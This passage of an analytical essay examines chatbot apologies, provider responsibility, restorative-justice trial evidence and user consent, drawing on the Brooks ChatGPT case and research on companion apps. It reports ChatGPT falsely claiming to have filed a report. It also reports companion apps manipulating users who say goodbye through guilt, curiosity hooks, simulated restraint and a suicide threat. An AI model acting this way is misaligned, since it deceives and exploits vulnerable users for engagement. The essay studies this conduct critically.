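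A false promise of this kind can do more damage than a refusal, because a user who believes it has no reason to look for a person who could help. Brooks did keep looking, and emailed OpenAI's support team. Nolan reports that the replies were largely generic or misdirected, and included advice on personalisation settings. The complaint says that after several emails a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

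OpenAI could prevent the false promise with fairly ordinary engineering. It could give ChatGPT a working tool for filing reports, have the tool return a reference number, and train the model never to mention a report without one. The user could then quote the number if nobody replied.

### How well the argument has aged

The examples in *Chatbot apologies* date from 2023 and 2024, and its claim about memory is the most outdated. It describes chatbots that remember nothing after the user closes the window, though it notes that better versions already remembered more. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi. Many systems now also work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so it is no longer generally true that chatbots can't plan or remember.

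This weakens the third step of the argument without refuting it. The philosophers have already said that better behaviour after an apology wouldn't show that a chatbot had a change of heart. Still, memory makes a modest commitment possible. A companion could save a note that it must not ask this user to stay when she says goodbye, and a model that reads the note before every reply would probably comply. This would protect only her, and only until the provider changed the model or deleted the note.

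Memory also has a less welcome side. Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT used what it had stored about him to keep him engaged.

#### Whether models have beliefs

The second and third steps depend on the claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which philosophers and computer scientists disagree about. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing beliefs and desires to language models in some cases. One common objection is that models fail at simple tasks, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the model receives the word in chunks instead of letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor thinking. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness, which Smith's twelfth feature, real sorrow, would presumably require.

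Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models act on something like beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked for 16 different outputs per case. In the medical cases, for example, they asked how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, whether a doctor should test for it, and whether the model would bet on it at given odds. If a model acts on something like a belief, a single number per case, inferred from some of its answers, should predict the others. For the most capable models it did, putting pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

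By contrast, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) found that models could give up even basic commitments, such as that the Earth is round, under conversational pressure, though some newer models resisted for longer. The two results are compatible, since a belief can guide behaviour and still be easy to change. For an apology, how easily the belief changes matters more than whether it guides behaviour. Brooks got his admission by arguing with ChatGPT, and a user who argued the other way the next day might have got ChatGPT to withdraw it.

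#### Whether models can report on themselves

Beliefs about kidney disease aren't first-person beliefs, so this evidence does little to weaken the second step. Research on introspection is more relevant. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, often before the insertion had affected any text they could have guessed it from. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and adds that models may make up the other details they give about the experience.

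Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one of them minded a noisy washing machine. Partway through training, the model's choices followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of how it was choosing hardly matched its choices (0.25). With more training, the correlation between descriptions and choices rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. The researchers could also tell models that described themselves accurately from those that didn't by looking inside them, because the accurate ones relied on more similar internal components for choosing and for reporting.

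That is a narrow laboratory result, but it is relevant to repair because a harmed user wants to know why the companion pleaded with her. A method like this might one day let engineers check whether the companion's explanation is accurate.

For now there is good reason to distrust what an AI system says about its own mind, whether it claims to be conscious or denies it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces what small models say about their own minds back to their training data. Stock denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text used in early training, but common in the example dialogues that developers chose for later training. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The models she studied are far smaller than ChatGPT, so the result may not carry over. If it does, "I take that seriously" and "I'm only a language model" are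 equally poor evidence of what is going on inside the system.

#### What an apology could still tell the user

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz concede that future chatbots might produce apologies that carry useful information. A chatbot could apologise only when it had done something wrong, and more strongly for more serious harm, and its apology could be a credible sign that it would avoid similar errors. Such an apology would be useful whether or not the chatbot felt anything, as a warning light is useful to a driver.

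Researchers could test whether an AI companion's apology predicts its behaviour without settling any question about minds. They could compare how often the companion repeats a harm after apologising for it and after not apologising. If it pleads with the user to stay at 37% of goodbyes in both cases, the apology doesn't help the user predict what will happen at the next goodbye. If it pleads at 5% of goodbyes after apologising and 37% otherwise, the user has a reason to pay attention to the apology. In most cases, though, the lower rate would depend on something the provider had done.

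### Why the provider is responsible

Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games to argue that AI companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't control every output. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, apparently because they identified with its hero. Goethe had complete control over the text, but a novelist can't watch people read or change the copies they own. Game developers can monitor players and release updates. AI companies have less control over the content than game developers, since the user and chatbot make up the story together, but they set the chatbot's initial personality, can monitor how people use it, and can restrict or change it after release. They also design it in ways that blur fiction and reality.

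Some people reject this as a moral panic or a simplistic way to blame technology companies for young people's mental health problems. They have a point when a user deliberately steers a character towards something dark and nobody could have expected the result. Ayrin wrote much of Leo's personality herself. But responsibility can vary with how much control and knowledge a provider had. A provider bears nearly all of the blame for a plea it wrote for every user, but less if its character turned possessive at a user's request.

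The Brooks case offers some evidence of what OpenAI could have known. Adler ran OpenAI's own detection tools on one of the conversations, and they flagged "over-validation" in 83% of more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His test suggests that detection was feasible, but he ran it afterwards, on a conversation he already knew had gone badly, so it doesn't show how many harmless chats the same tools would flag.

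Companies have no feelings, so a company's apology, like a chatbot's, would fail on the twelfth feature of Smith's test, except through the people who speak for it. Its employees can regret what they did. The company itself can still do most of what people want from someone who is sorry. OpenAI, for example, can keep a promise for years, pay money, change its products and answer in court if it doesn't.

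### Restorative justice with companies

A few regulators have used restorative methods with companies. The best-known example comes from Australia, where around 1990 agents of the insurer Colonial Mutual Life used misleading tactics to sell policies in remote Aboriginal communities, many of them to buyers who could barely read the contracts. According to the criminologist John Braithwaite, who served on the country's competition and consumer regulator at the time, senior managers travelled to Wujal Wujal in Queensland, met the people their company had cheated, and slept on mattresses on the floor as their hosts did. The company compensated about 2,000 policyholders, paid for consumer education and dismissed around 80 employees and agents. The investigation also led regulators to similar practices at other insurers.

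This is a strong example of all four parts of repair, but it is a single case, told by someone with a stake in the method. A regulator that could have gone to court was also present. Braithwaite is open about this, and recommends that regulators start with persuasion and restorative meetings and escalate to penalties when a company doesn't cooperate.

Comparative evidence is scarcer. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied inspections of Australian nursing homes in the early 1990s. Homes whose inspectors expressed clear disapproval but treated managers with respect complied better with the rules two years later. Compliance fell where inspectors treated managers as bad people, and didn't improve where inspectors were lenient. The inspectors weren't randomly assigned, and an inspection isn't a meeting with victims, but the study gives some support to the idea that how an authority confronts an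 organisation affects what the organisation does next.

An AI provider could copy the visit to Wujal Wujal quite closely. The product manager responsible for farewell messages could meet five users who had stayed up consoling a companion chatbot, and hear what it was like. Scale would be harder to deal with, because Colonial Mutual's managers could meet one community in one place, while a chatbot's harmed users may live in many countries and not know about each other.

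### Why lawyers discourage admissions

A lawyer advising that product manager would probably tell her to stay at home. In American courts, the other side can generally use a party's own statements as evidence against it, and whatever the company admits to one user may help thousands of others sue it. The Brooks complaint, for example, has a section headed "ChatGPT And OpenAI Acknowledge the Manipulation", which quotes both the support agent's email and ChatGPT's apology.

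It isn't clear that a court would treat a chatbot's "That's on me" as an admission by its provider. But in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer about fares. Providers therefore have a legal motive to train chatbots to apologise more vaguely.

Many places have laws that protect apologies, but what they cover varies widely. California keeps expressions of sympathy after an accident out of evidence, but not admissions of fault, and its definition of an accident excludes wilful acts. A company might be protected there if it said "We're sorry this happened to you", but not if it said "We wrote that line to keep you online". Ontario's Apology Act of 2009 also protects apologies that admit fault, and it prevents an apology from voiding the company's insurance. Brooks lives in Ontario, but he sued in Los Angeles, where California's rules of evidence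 would ordinarily apply. Neither law shields internal documents, which can prove the same facts.

California's rule may protect the wrong kind of apology. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), the law professor Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement. 52% were inclined to accept without an apology, compared with 73% when the cyclist took responsibility and 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy. The accident was imaginary and the injuries were modest, so the exact numbers don't matter much, but sympathy without responsibility may well annoy people.

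Staying silent about harm doesn't always save an organisation money. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, apologising and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. New claims fell by about a third. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but admitting errors evidently didn't ruin the hospitals. The comparison with AI is limited because a surgeon's mistake usually concerns one patient, while a company's admission that it designed its AI's farewells to make users feel guilty concerns everyone who received one.

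Most disputes end in a settlement, and settlements usually state that the company admits no fault. American agencies often accept similar wording in consent orders. This gets people paid sooner, but it conflicts with restorative justice, which depends on an admission of responsibility. Confidential mediation is one way around this conflict. California generally keeps what people say in mediation out of later civil cases, so the company could admit its fault to the user there. She would hear the truth about her own case, but she couldn't use the admission in civil court if the talks failed, and other users would never learn of it. Some harmed users might accept these limits, since the usual response to AI harm is a public statement and compensation is rare.

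### Dividing the work

The model can do the parts of accountability that consist of giving information. It can help the user find what it said to her and when, correct its false statements, admit that its plea was manipulative, and direct her to a reporting channel that works. With a saved instruction, it can also stop repeating the behaviour towards her. These steps are useful, but the provider should check them because the model can confidently describe sending a report that it never sent.

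Only the provider can find out from its records and staff how the harm happened. It also decides whether to remove the cause for every user, and it has the money for compensation. It has the standing to accept blame, and a regulator or court can hold it to its promises. If the model's apology is inconsistent with the provider's conduct, the user should go by the conduct.

Neither the AI system nor its maker can feel guilty in the way Smith's ideal requires, although the engineer who wrote the plea might. They also cannot give Brooks back the three weeks or undo the emails he sent to security agencies in his own name. Brooks decides whether to forgive anyone for it.

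## What trials of restorative justice found for victims and for reoffending

The meeting at Wujal Wujal is a single case, but restorative conferences for crimes between individuals have been tested in randomised trials. Since the mid-1990s, researchers in Australia, Britain and the United States have compared cases offered a conference with cases handled by ordinary justice. They measured whether the offenders reoffended and whether the victims felt better. The benefits to victims matter more here, because they might carry over to someone harmed by a chatbot even if the chatbot can't feel remorse.

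Sherman, Strang and colleagues (2014) pooled ten of these trials in *Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews. The conferences followed much the same format. A facilitator, usually a police officer, spoke to each side alone and later brought everyone together in private, seated in a circle. The offender described the crime, the victim and the others described the harm it had caused, and then the whole group discussed how to repair it. During a break, the facilitator wrote up the agreement. The offender signed it, and a court or police unit kept a copy to check whether the offender complied. Conferences usually lasted one to three hours.

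### Counting everyone assigned to a conference

Many planned conferences never took place, because offenders didn't cooperate or facilitators failed to organise them. In a Canberra trial, only 83 of the 122 young property offenders assigned to conferences (68%) had one.

Comparing only those 83 with the offenders who went to court would be misleading. Suppose conferences have no effect, and researchers assign 100 offenders to conferences and 100 to court. Each group contains 70 cooperative people, of whom 21 will reoffend, and 30 uncooperative people, of whom 24 will, so 45 people reoffend in each group. If only the 70 cooperative people attend their conferences, the reoffending rate among those who attend is 30%, compared with 45% in the court group, so conferences appear to reduce reoffending even though they have no effect.

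An *intention-to-treat* analysis avoids this error by comparing everyone assigned to a conference with everyone assigned to the alternative, whatever they actually did. In the example, it compares 45 with 45 and correctly shows no effect. But if conferences work, including people who never had one dilutes the result. Still, a government or company deciding whether to offer conferences needs to know the effect of the whole policy, including the meetings that fall through.

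### Reoffending in the ten trials

The ten trials covered 1,880 offenders, from teenagers who had stolen something to adults convicted of robbery or serious assault. All had accepted responsibility. Offenders and victims had both agreed to take part before random assignment, so the results apply only to willing pairs. The review left out two trials in which people were asked after assignment. The researchers counted new convictions over the next two years, except in Indianapolis, where they counted arrests.

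On average, reoffending was 0.155 standard deviations lower in the conference groups (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25), which is a small effect. The standard deviation measures how much offenders vary in their number of new offences. If new offences followed a bell curve, which they don't quite, a randomly chosen offender from the conference group would have fewer new offences than one from the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if conferences had no effect.

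Nine of the ten trials favoured conferences, but only one had a statistically significant result on its own. The other results are weak evidence against an effect, because eight of the trials had fewer than 200 offenders, too few to detect such a small effect reliably. If conferences made no difference, each trial would be about as likely to favour them as not, and the chance of nine or more out of ten favouring them would be about 1 in 93. In the pooled analysis, which also accounts for the size of each effect, the corresponding probability is about 1 in 1,000.

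The financial benefit is harder to estimate. For the seven British trials, Sherman and colleagues put the value of the crimes prevented at between £3.70 and £8.10 for every pound spent on conferences, with London lowest. But a longer version of the review, *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013), gave London the highest figure, at £14. The estimates depend on how analysts compare the groups, and one very serious crime can cost as much as many thefts.

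Conferences did somewhat better when they supplemented the ordinary process, with an average effect of 0.19 in eight trials. In the two Canberra trials, where a conference replaced prosecution, the average was almost zero because a good result for violent crime cancelled out a bad one for property crime. The difference between the two sets of trials could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The classification is also rough, since the eight trials include Indianapolis, where conferences replaced other alternatives to court. This gives only weak support for offering harmed users a meeting alongside a lawsuit or regulatory penalty rather than in place of one.

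The bad result in Canberra may come mainly from one group. Among Aboriginal participants in the property trial, the change in offending from before to after was over 200% worse with conferences. *Victim Evaluations of Face-to-Face Restorative Justice Conferences* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2006) puts the Aboriginal share of offenders in the two Canberra trials at about 10%, so the figure probably comes from a few dozen people at most. Police officers ran the conferences in police stations, and a marginalised teenager may have felt more cornered than welcomed, though the trial didn't test this. A provider that offered meetings to its users would need to check whether the meetings harmed a particular group, because a favourable average could hide that harm.

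Sherman and Strang helped design or run most of the trials they reviewed, which is a reason for caution. However, independent teams analysed eight of the trials, and the two that Sherman and Strang's own team analysed had the worst average result.

### Trials and reviews of young offenders

A newer American trial had much more striking results. Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, studied Make-it-Right, a San Francisco programme for 13- to 17-year-olds who faced felony charges such as burglary or car theft. The trial randomly assigned 99 teenagers to be offered the programme and 44 to be prosecuted. At the conference, the teenager read an apology letter aloud, and everyone agreed on a plan that might include restitution, tutoring or chores at home. A caseworker then met the teenager every week. If the teenager completed the plan,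 the prosecutor never filed charges.

Within six months, police had rearrested 43% of the teenagers who faced prosecution (19 of 44). The rate was 19 percentage points lower among those assigned to Make-it-Right (about 24 of 99). Because the groups were small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 35 points. This is an intention-to-treat result, so it counts everyone assigned to the programme, of whom 81% enrolled and 53% completed it. For those who enrolled, the estimated reduction was 23 points. After four years, the difference between the assigned groups was 27 points, although the researchers could follow fewer teenagers for that long.

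The trial doesn't show that the meeting itself caused the improvement, because teenagers who completed the programme also avoided prosecution and received months of weekly support, either of which might have caused it. Some victims didn't attend, so a surrogate took their place, usually a friend or relative or someone who had experienced a similar crime. A harmed user would instead need someone to stand in for the chatbot.

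Reviews of many programmes also find a reduction, but most of the studies they include are weak. *Restorative justice programs and practices in juvenile justice* (Kimbrell, Wilson and Olaghere, 2023) combined 79 evaluations from 57 studies and found an average reduction in later delinquency of 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.14 to 0.32). This is larger than the Campbell figure, but 61 of the evaluations did not use random assignment. In the 18 that did, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Staff may refer the young people who seem least likely to reoffend, which would make restorative programmes look more effective than they are.

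Selective publication may also inflate the results, because researchers and journals tend to prefer positive findings. *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices*, an older Department of Justice Canada meta-analysis of 35 programmes, found an average effect on reoffending of 0.12 in published evaluations and 0.04 in unpublished ones. This difference could be due to chance.

The most recent review is *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people* (Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025), for Britain's Youth Endowment Fund. It reports results as odds ratios. The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't, so if 50 of 100 young people reoffend, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 0.75 would lower those odds to 0.75, or three who reoffend for every four who don't, which is about 43 in 100.

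| Whom the analysis counts | Odds ratio (95% interval) | If 50 of 100 comparison youths reoffend | If 20 of 100 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people who took part | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.89) | About 43 would (39 to 47) | About 16 would |
| Everyone assigned to take part | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) | About 44 would (40 to 48) | About 16 would |

Dilution would explain the slightly weaker result for everyone assigned, but the two estimates come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure the effect of dilution. Skinner and colleagues have low confidence in both figures. None of the randomised studies was at low risk of bias, results varied widely between programmes, and most participants were White males in the United States and Australia.

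These studies also can't show whether restorative justice works better than *diversion*, keeping a young person out of court. Most compared restorative programmes with formal prosecution, which itself seems to increase reoffending, so a programme could look good mainly because its participants weren't prosecuted. *Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Principles in Juvenile Justice* (2017), an earlier meta-analysis, found the largest reductions in delinquency among cautioning and diversion programmes, which strengthens this suspicion.

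Conferences probably reduce reoffending modestly among offenders who agree to them, but it is much less certain how much of the reduction comes from meeting the victim.

### What victims gained

The effects on victims are larger and more consistent than the effects on reoffending. A 2013 review by Strang and colleagues compared victims in the conference groups with victims whose cases went through the usual process.

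| Outcome | Where | Conference group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with how the justice system handled the case | Canberra | 60% | 46% |
| | Seven British trials | 72% | 60% |
| | Indianapolis | 92% | 68% |
| Received an apology | Canberra | 72% | 19% |
| | London, burglary | 96% | 7% |
| | London, robbery | 100% | 14% |
| Thought the apology sincere | Canberra, violent crime | 58% | 11% |
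| | London, burglary | 57% | 7% |
| | London, robbery | 79% | 11% |
| Expected the offender to do it to them again | Canberra | 5% | 18% |
| Angry about how the case was handled | Canberra, property crime | 14% | 29% |
| | Canberra, violent crime | 24% | 39% |
| Would harm the offender if they had the chance | Canberra, violent crime | 9% | 45% |
| | London, robbery | 3% | 14% |

Almost 90% of the Canberra victims wanted an apology. Few got one when the case went to court, and those who did had to arrange it separately. Money mattered less to them, and few victims in either group received any. Still, Department of Justice Canada found in eight studies that offenders were considerably more likely to complete restitution after a restorative programme. It also found higher victim satisfaction in 12 of the 13 programmes that measured it.

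These comparisons are weaker than they look because the researchers randomly assigned offenders or cases rather than individual victims. Many victims also gave no interview. In London, researchers interviewed a victim in 59% of the conference cases but only 42% of the others, and the victims who declined may have felt differently from those who took part. This could explain some of a 12-point difference in satisfaction, but it can hardly explain why nearly all the victims in one group received an apology and very few in the other did.

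The London trials also measured post-traumatic stress symptoms, such as distressing memories of the crime, in 192 victims of burglary or robbery. Angel, Sherman and colleagues, in *Short-term effects of restorative justice conferences on post-traumatic stress symptoms*, report that 49% fewer victims in the conference group had symptoms at a clinical level. The average difference in symptoms was barely statistically significant. The 2013 review had reported a result slightly short of significance (p = 0.07), both soon after the case and six months later. Nobody had measured the symptoms before the conferences, so the groups may have differed from the start. The result is promising but needs to be replicated.

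Strang and colleagues interviewed 210 victims in Canberra and three parts of England about how they had felt towards the offender before and after a restorative justice conference. At every site, fewer victims felt afraid or angry afterwards, and more felt sympathetic. Among victims of young offenders in Northumbria, in north-east England, 87% had been angry beforehand and 17% were angry afterwards. These figures have no comparison group, and victims recalled their earlier feelings only after the conference, so time or faulty memory could explain some of the change.

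One of the victims, Nancy, let a stranger into her home, and he stole her purse, phone and jewellery while she made him tea. She lost her confidence and rarely went out. At the conference she learned that he hadn't singled her out, and her daughter later said Nancy felt comfortable talking to young people again. Victims often arrive asking "why me?", and most of the London victims felt better about it after hearing the offender's answer.

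### Victims who felt worse, or too safe

In follow-up calls, 10% of victims in London (about 13 people) and 3% in Northumbria (about 4) reported negative consequences after their conference. Strang and colleagues consider an unremorseful offender a significant risk. Courts may do little for victims, but they rarely seat them in a circle with such an offender. The researchers could not predict which victims a conference would help or harm.

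Victims who expected a conference but never got one were among the most dissatisfied. A provider that promised a harmed user a meeting with its product manager and then cancelled on legal advice could well leave her angrier than if it had promised nothing.

Some victims may also have been more reassured than they should have been. In the Canberra property trial, 31% of victims in the conference group thought the offender would do the same to somebody else, compared with 54% in the court group. Yet this was the only one of the ten trials in which the conference group went on to offend more than the court group, though the difference was not significant.

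Another case shows that a victim can recover even when the offenders do not follow through on what was agreed. Three schoolgirls had beaten up a fourth so badly that hospital staff feared a permanent spinal injury. They apologised repeatedly at the conference, and the victim answered, "I want to believe you but I'm scared to." The group agreed on counselling and anger management classes for the attackers, a course to build the victim's self-worth, and reports to the families on her progress. None of this happened, but the victim went back to school straight away and said she was no longer afraid.

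The relief was a real benefit to her, since she got her school life back. But the same relief could be as dangerous as a convincing apology for the user of a manipulative AI companion if the provider hadn't removed the farewell pleas.

### Why conferences might reduce reoffending

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the effect on offenders:

- *Shame followed by acceptance.* Braithwaite, the criminologist who described the Wujal Wujal visit, calls this *reintegrative shaming*. The group condemns what the offender did but treats the offender as a worthwhile person and offers a way back. Shame without acceptance can do damage, because the offender may come to think of themselves as a criminal.
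- *Fair treatment.* People are more willing to follow rules when the authorities listen to them and treat them with respect. Sherman's theory of defiance predicts the reverse for humiliation: an offender whom the victim's family harangues for an hour may leave resentful and offend more.
- *Shared emotion.* The sociologist Randall Collins argues that a gathering can change people when they are physically together, know who belongs to the group, concentrate on the same thing and come to share a mood. A conference meets these conditions when an offender starts to cry as the victim describes the injury and the others in the room feel it too. The group's shared feeling then strengthens the offender's commitment to its moral rules.

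No trial has compared these explanations. Sherman and colleagues say their review assesses a policy, not a theory, but they find some support for shared emotion as the explanation. In the Australian trials, offenders reoffended less after more emotionally intense conferences. The average effect was also larger for violent crimes (0.20) than for property crimes (close to zero), and violent crimes usually provoke stronger feelings. Neither finding is conclusive. Offenders who already feel remorse might make conferences more intense and also be less likely to reoffend, and the difference between violent and property crimes wasn't statistically significant.

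Skinner and colleagues scored youth programmes from 0 to 9 for features such as preparation, the victim's presence, and the offender's expressions of guilt. In the intention-to-treat analysis, each extra point was associated with 7.4% lower odds of reoffending. This fits all three explanations, but it could also reflect better funding if better-funded programmes had more of these features.

The importance of emotion also explains why the Campbell review excluded crimes without a personal victim. Sherman and colleagues left out trials of conferences for drink-driving and for shoplifting from companies because the offenders met nobody whose suffering they had personally caused and with whom they could empathise. These conferences also seemed to be shorter, with fewer tears. The two trials had opposite results, so excluding them did not change the review's conclusions.

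A conference with a chatbot would have the reverse problem. The lonely user would be there to describe her sleepless night, but there is no good evidence that the chatbot, in the offender's role, could feel anything about it. All three explanations require an offender with feelings. Shame works only on someone who cares what others think, respectful treatment matters only to someone who could resent being humiliated, and a mood can be shared only with someone who has moods. Training the model on the transcript might reduce the pleas, but that would be a technical correction that doesn't require a conference.

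A product manager who heard the user's story, by contrast, might be ashamed and quickly remove the pleas. But the trials measured whether individual offenders, such as burglars, reoffended, whereas a company's product depends on many people, including some who would never meet the user. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the reoffending figures about how often an AI companion would repeat a harm.

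### What could help a victim without a remorseful offender

The explanations for victims' recovery depend less on the offender's feelings. Strang and colleagues compare a conference to exposure therapy, in which people lose their fear by revisiting a frightening memory somewhere safe. They also suggest that victims stop blaming themselves once they learn why the offender chose them, although the 2013 review found no consistent difference in self-blame between conference and comparison groups. An apology can also restore a victim's standing, because the person who overpowered her now has to admit being in the wrong.

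The answer to "why me?" carries over best to AI harms, because it only has to be true. A provider can look up and tell the user whether its app sent the plea to everyone or picked out users who seemed lonely. If everyone received it, the user might be relieved, like Nancy, that nobody had targeted her. It could also hurt to learn that a plea that seemed meant for her alone was a standard message.

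Exposure applies less well here because it treats fear, and the user is more likely to miss Jessie than to be afraid of her. A long emotional conversation with the companion might revive the attachment instead of weakening it. We can learn little about this from the trials, since the sites in Canberra and England excluded domestic violence, the crime in which victims are most likely to be attached to the person who harmed them.

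Apologies are the hardest part of restorative justice to apply to harm caused by an AI system. If victims benefit from seeing that someone is sorry, a chatbot's message probably won't be enough, and an employee would have to apologize in person. Even then, the user might not believe the apology. In the London burglary trial, 96% of victims in the conference group received an apology, but only 57% thought it was sincere.

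## Whether a manipulated user can freely agree to repair

In the ten pooled trials, victims had agreed to meet the offender before anyone knew which cases would get a conference. The user who stayed up past midnight would also have to agree to a meeting, but her AI companion, Jessie, has already changed her behaviour by exploiting her attachment. If she says she wants to make up with Jessie, she may mean it, or she may be giving in to its pleas again.

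### What consent requires

Victim-offender dialogue in American prisons sets a demanding standard. Corrections departments in more than 20 states offer it. According to Judicature's *Restorative justice*, the victim must start the process, both sides must agree, the offender must be willing to take responsibility, and trained practitioners prepare each side separately.

Four conditions underlie such rules. The victim needs information about what happened and what the meeting will involve. She needs a real alternative, so that refusing doesn't leave her with nothing. She must be free to withdraw, even halfway through the meeting. And the offender must already have admitted the act, or the victim may spend the meeting trying to prove it happened.

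A "Make up with Jessie?" button in the app would probably fail on all four. The user wouldn't know whether someone had designed the pleas, she might lose the companion if she refused, she would face another plea if she backed out, and nobody would have admitted anything. Companion apps also have a poor record of informing users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of such apps, recorded 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information and 100 cases of manipulative design in how the apps presented choices. Paradot, for example, described the paid version of its companion as "smarter, more emotionally aware".

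### The people who said no in Bethlehem

Strang and colleagues call conferences without consent "arguably unethical". Consent also affects what we can learn from the trials. For example, from 1995, police in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, offered conferences to young people arrested for the first time for fairly minor offences. In two experiments, researchers randomly assigned cases to a conference or to court, and the police asked for consent only afterwards. If either side declined, or the offender didn't admit responsibility, the case went through the normal channels, according to *Bethlehem Police Family Group Conferencing Project, 1993-1997*.

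*Restorative Policing Experiment* (McCold and Wachtel, 1998) found that 42% of assigned cases reached a conference, with 50% of property cases and 32% of violent cases doing so. Offenders were more likely than victims to refuse in property cases, while victims were more likely to refuse in violent ones.

Within a year, police rearrested 20% of the violent offenders who had a conference, 48% of those whose conference didn't go ahead, and 35% of those assigned to court. The combined rate for everyone assigned to a conference was about 39%, slightly worse than for court, so comparing 20% with 35% overstates how well conferences worked. McCold and Wachtel attribute the low rate among participants mainly to the kind of offender who chose to take part. Strang and colleagues left both experiments out of their review because so many people refused after assignment.

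A provider could easily make the same mistake. A 90% satisfaction rate among users who met its staff would mean little without the number who declined to meet. In Bethlehem, 96% of the victims who took part said it had been their own choice, but that figure leaves out the victims who stayed away.

The refusals are also reassuring in one respect, because they show that people could say no. If nearly every harmed user accepts a provider's offer, the offer may be very good, or the provider may have made it hard to refuse.

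### What companions do when users say goodbye

The farewell research by De Freitas and colleagues is the best evidence on how companion apps influence a user's decision to leave. They tested six popular apps, 200 times each, by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

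The researchers then ran preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance. The abstract mentions four, but the paper describes three, with almost 3,500 American adults in total. In the first, the Jessie experiment, 1,161 people each received one of six replies to their goodbye. An "End Conversation" button was on the screen, and they could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
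|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A friendly goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Jessie "grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
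| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. One answered Jessie's repeated pleas with "You have been more than enough".

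In the second experiment, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In the third, people read and rated a farewell exchange from a fictional app. They recognised the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. So a harmed user may not list the hook, the most effective tactic, among her complaints.

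Jessie's guilt appeal was the weakest of the five, adding only about 26 seconds on average. But these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt didn't explain their behaviour. The researchers had expected this because people mostly feel guilty towards someone they are close to. A guilt appeal could have much more effect on someone who has talked to the companion every night for a year, though nobody has tested this.

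### What a wish to stay tells us

Most people in the experiment who kept writing to Jessie also said they wanted to leave. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that someone wants to stay, and a provider shouldn't treat a user's return to the app as acceptance of its apology.

An explicit "I want to stay" is better evidence, but the user says it under pressure to stay. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 harmed users want to make up with their companion, and the companion's pleas get half of the other 50 to agree anyway. Then 75 users say yes, a third of them without meaning it, while all 25 who say no mean it. A wish to stay therefore needs more checking than a wish to leave. If a user's friends were shaming her into deleting the app, her wish to leave would need checking too.

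Interviews with users suggest that making up can keep people in the relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages, so she had to pay to continue. Another woman tried to leave a possessive Character.AI companion, and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She left, but the threat frightened her and made her wary of trying another AI relationship.

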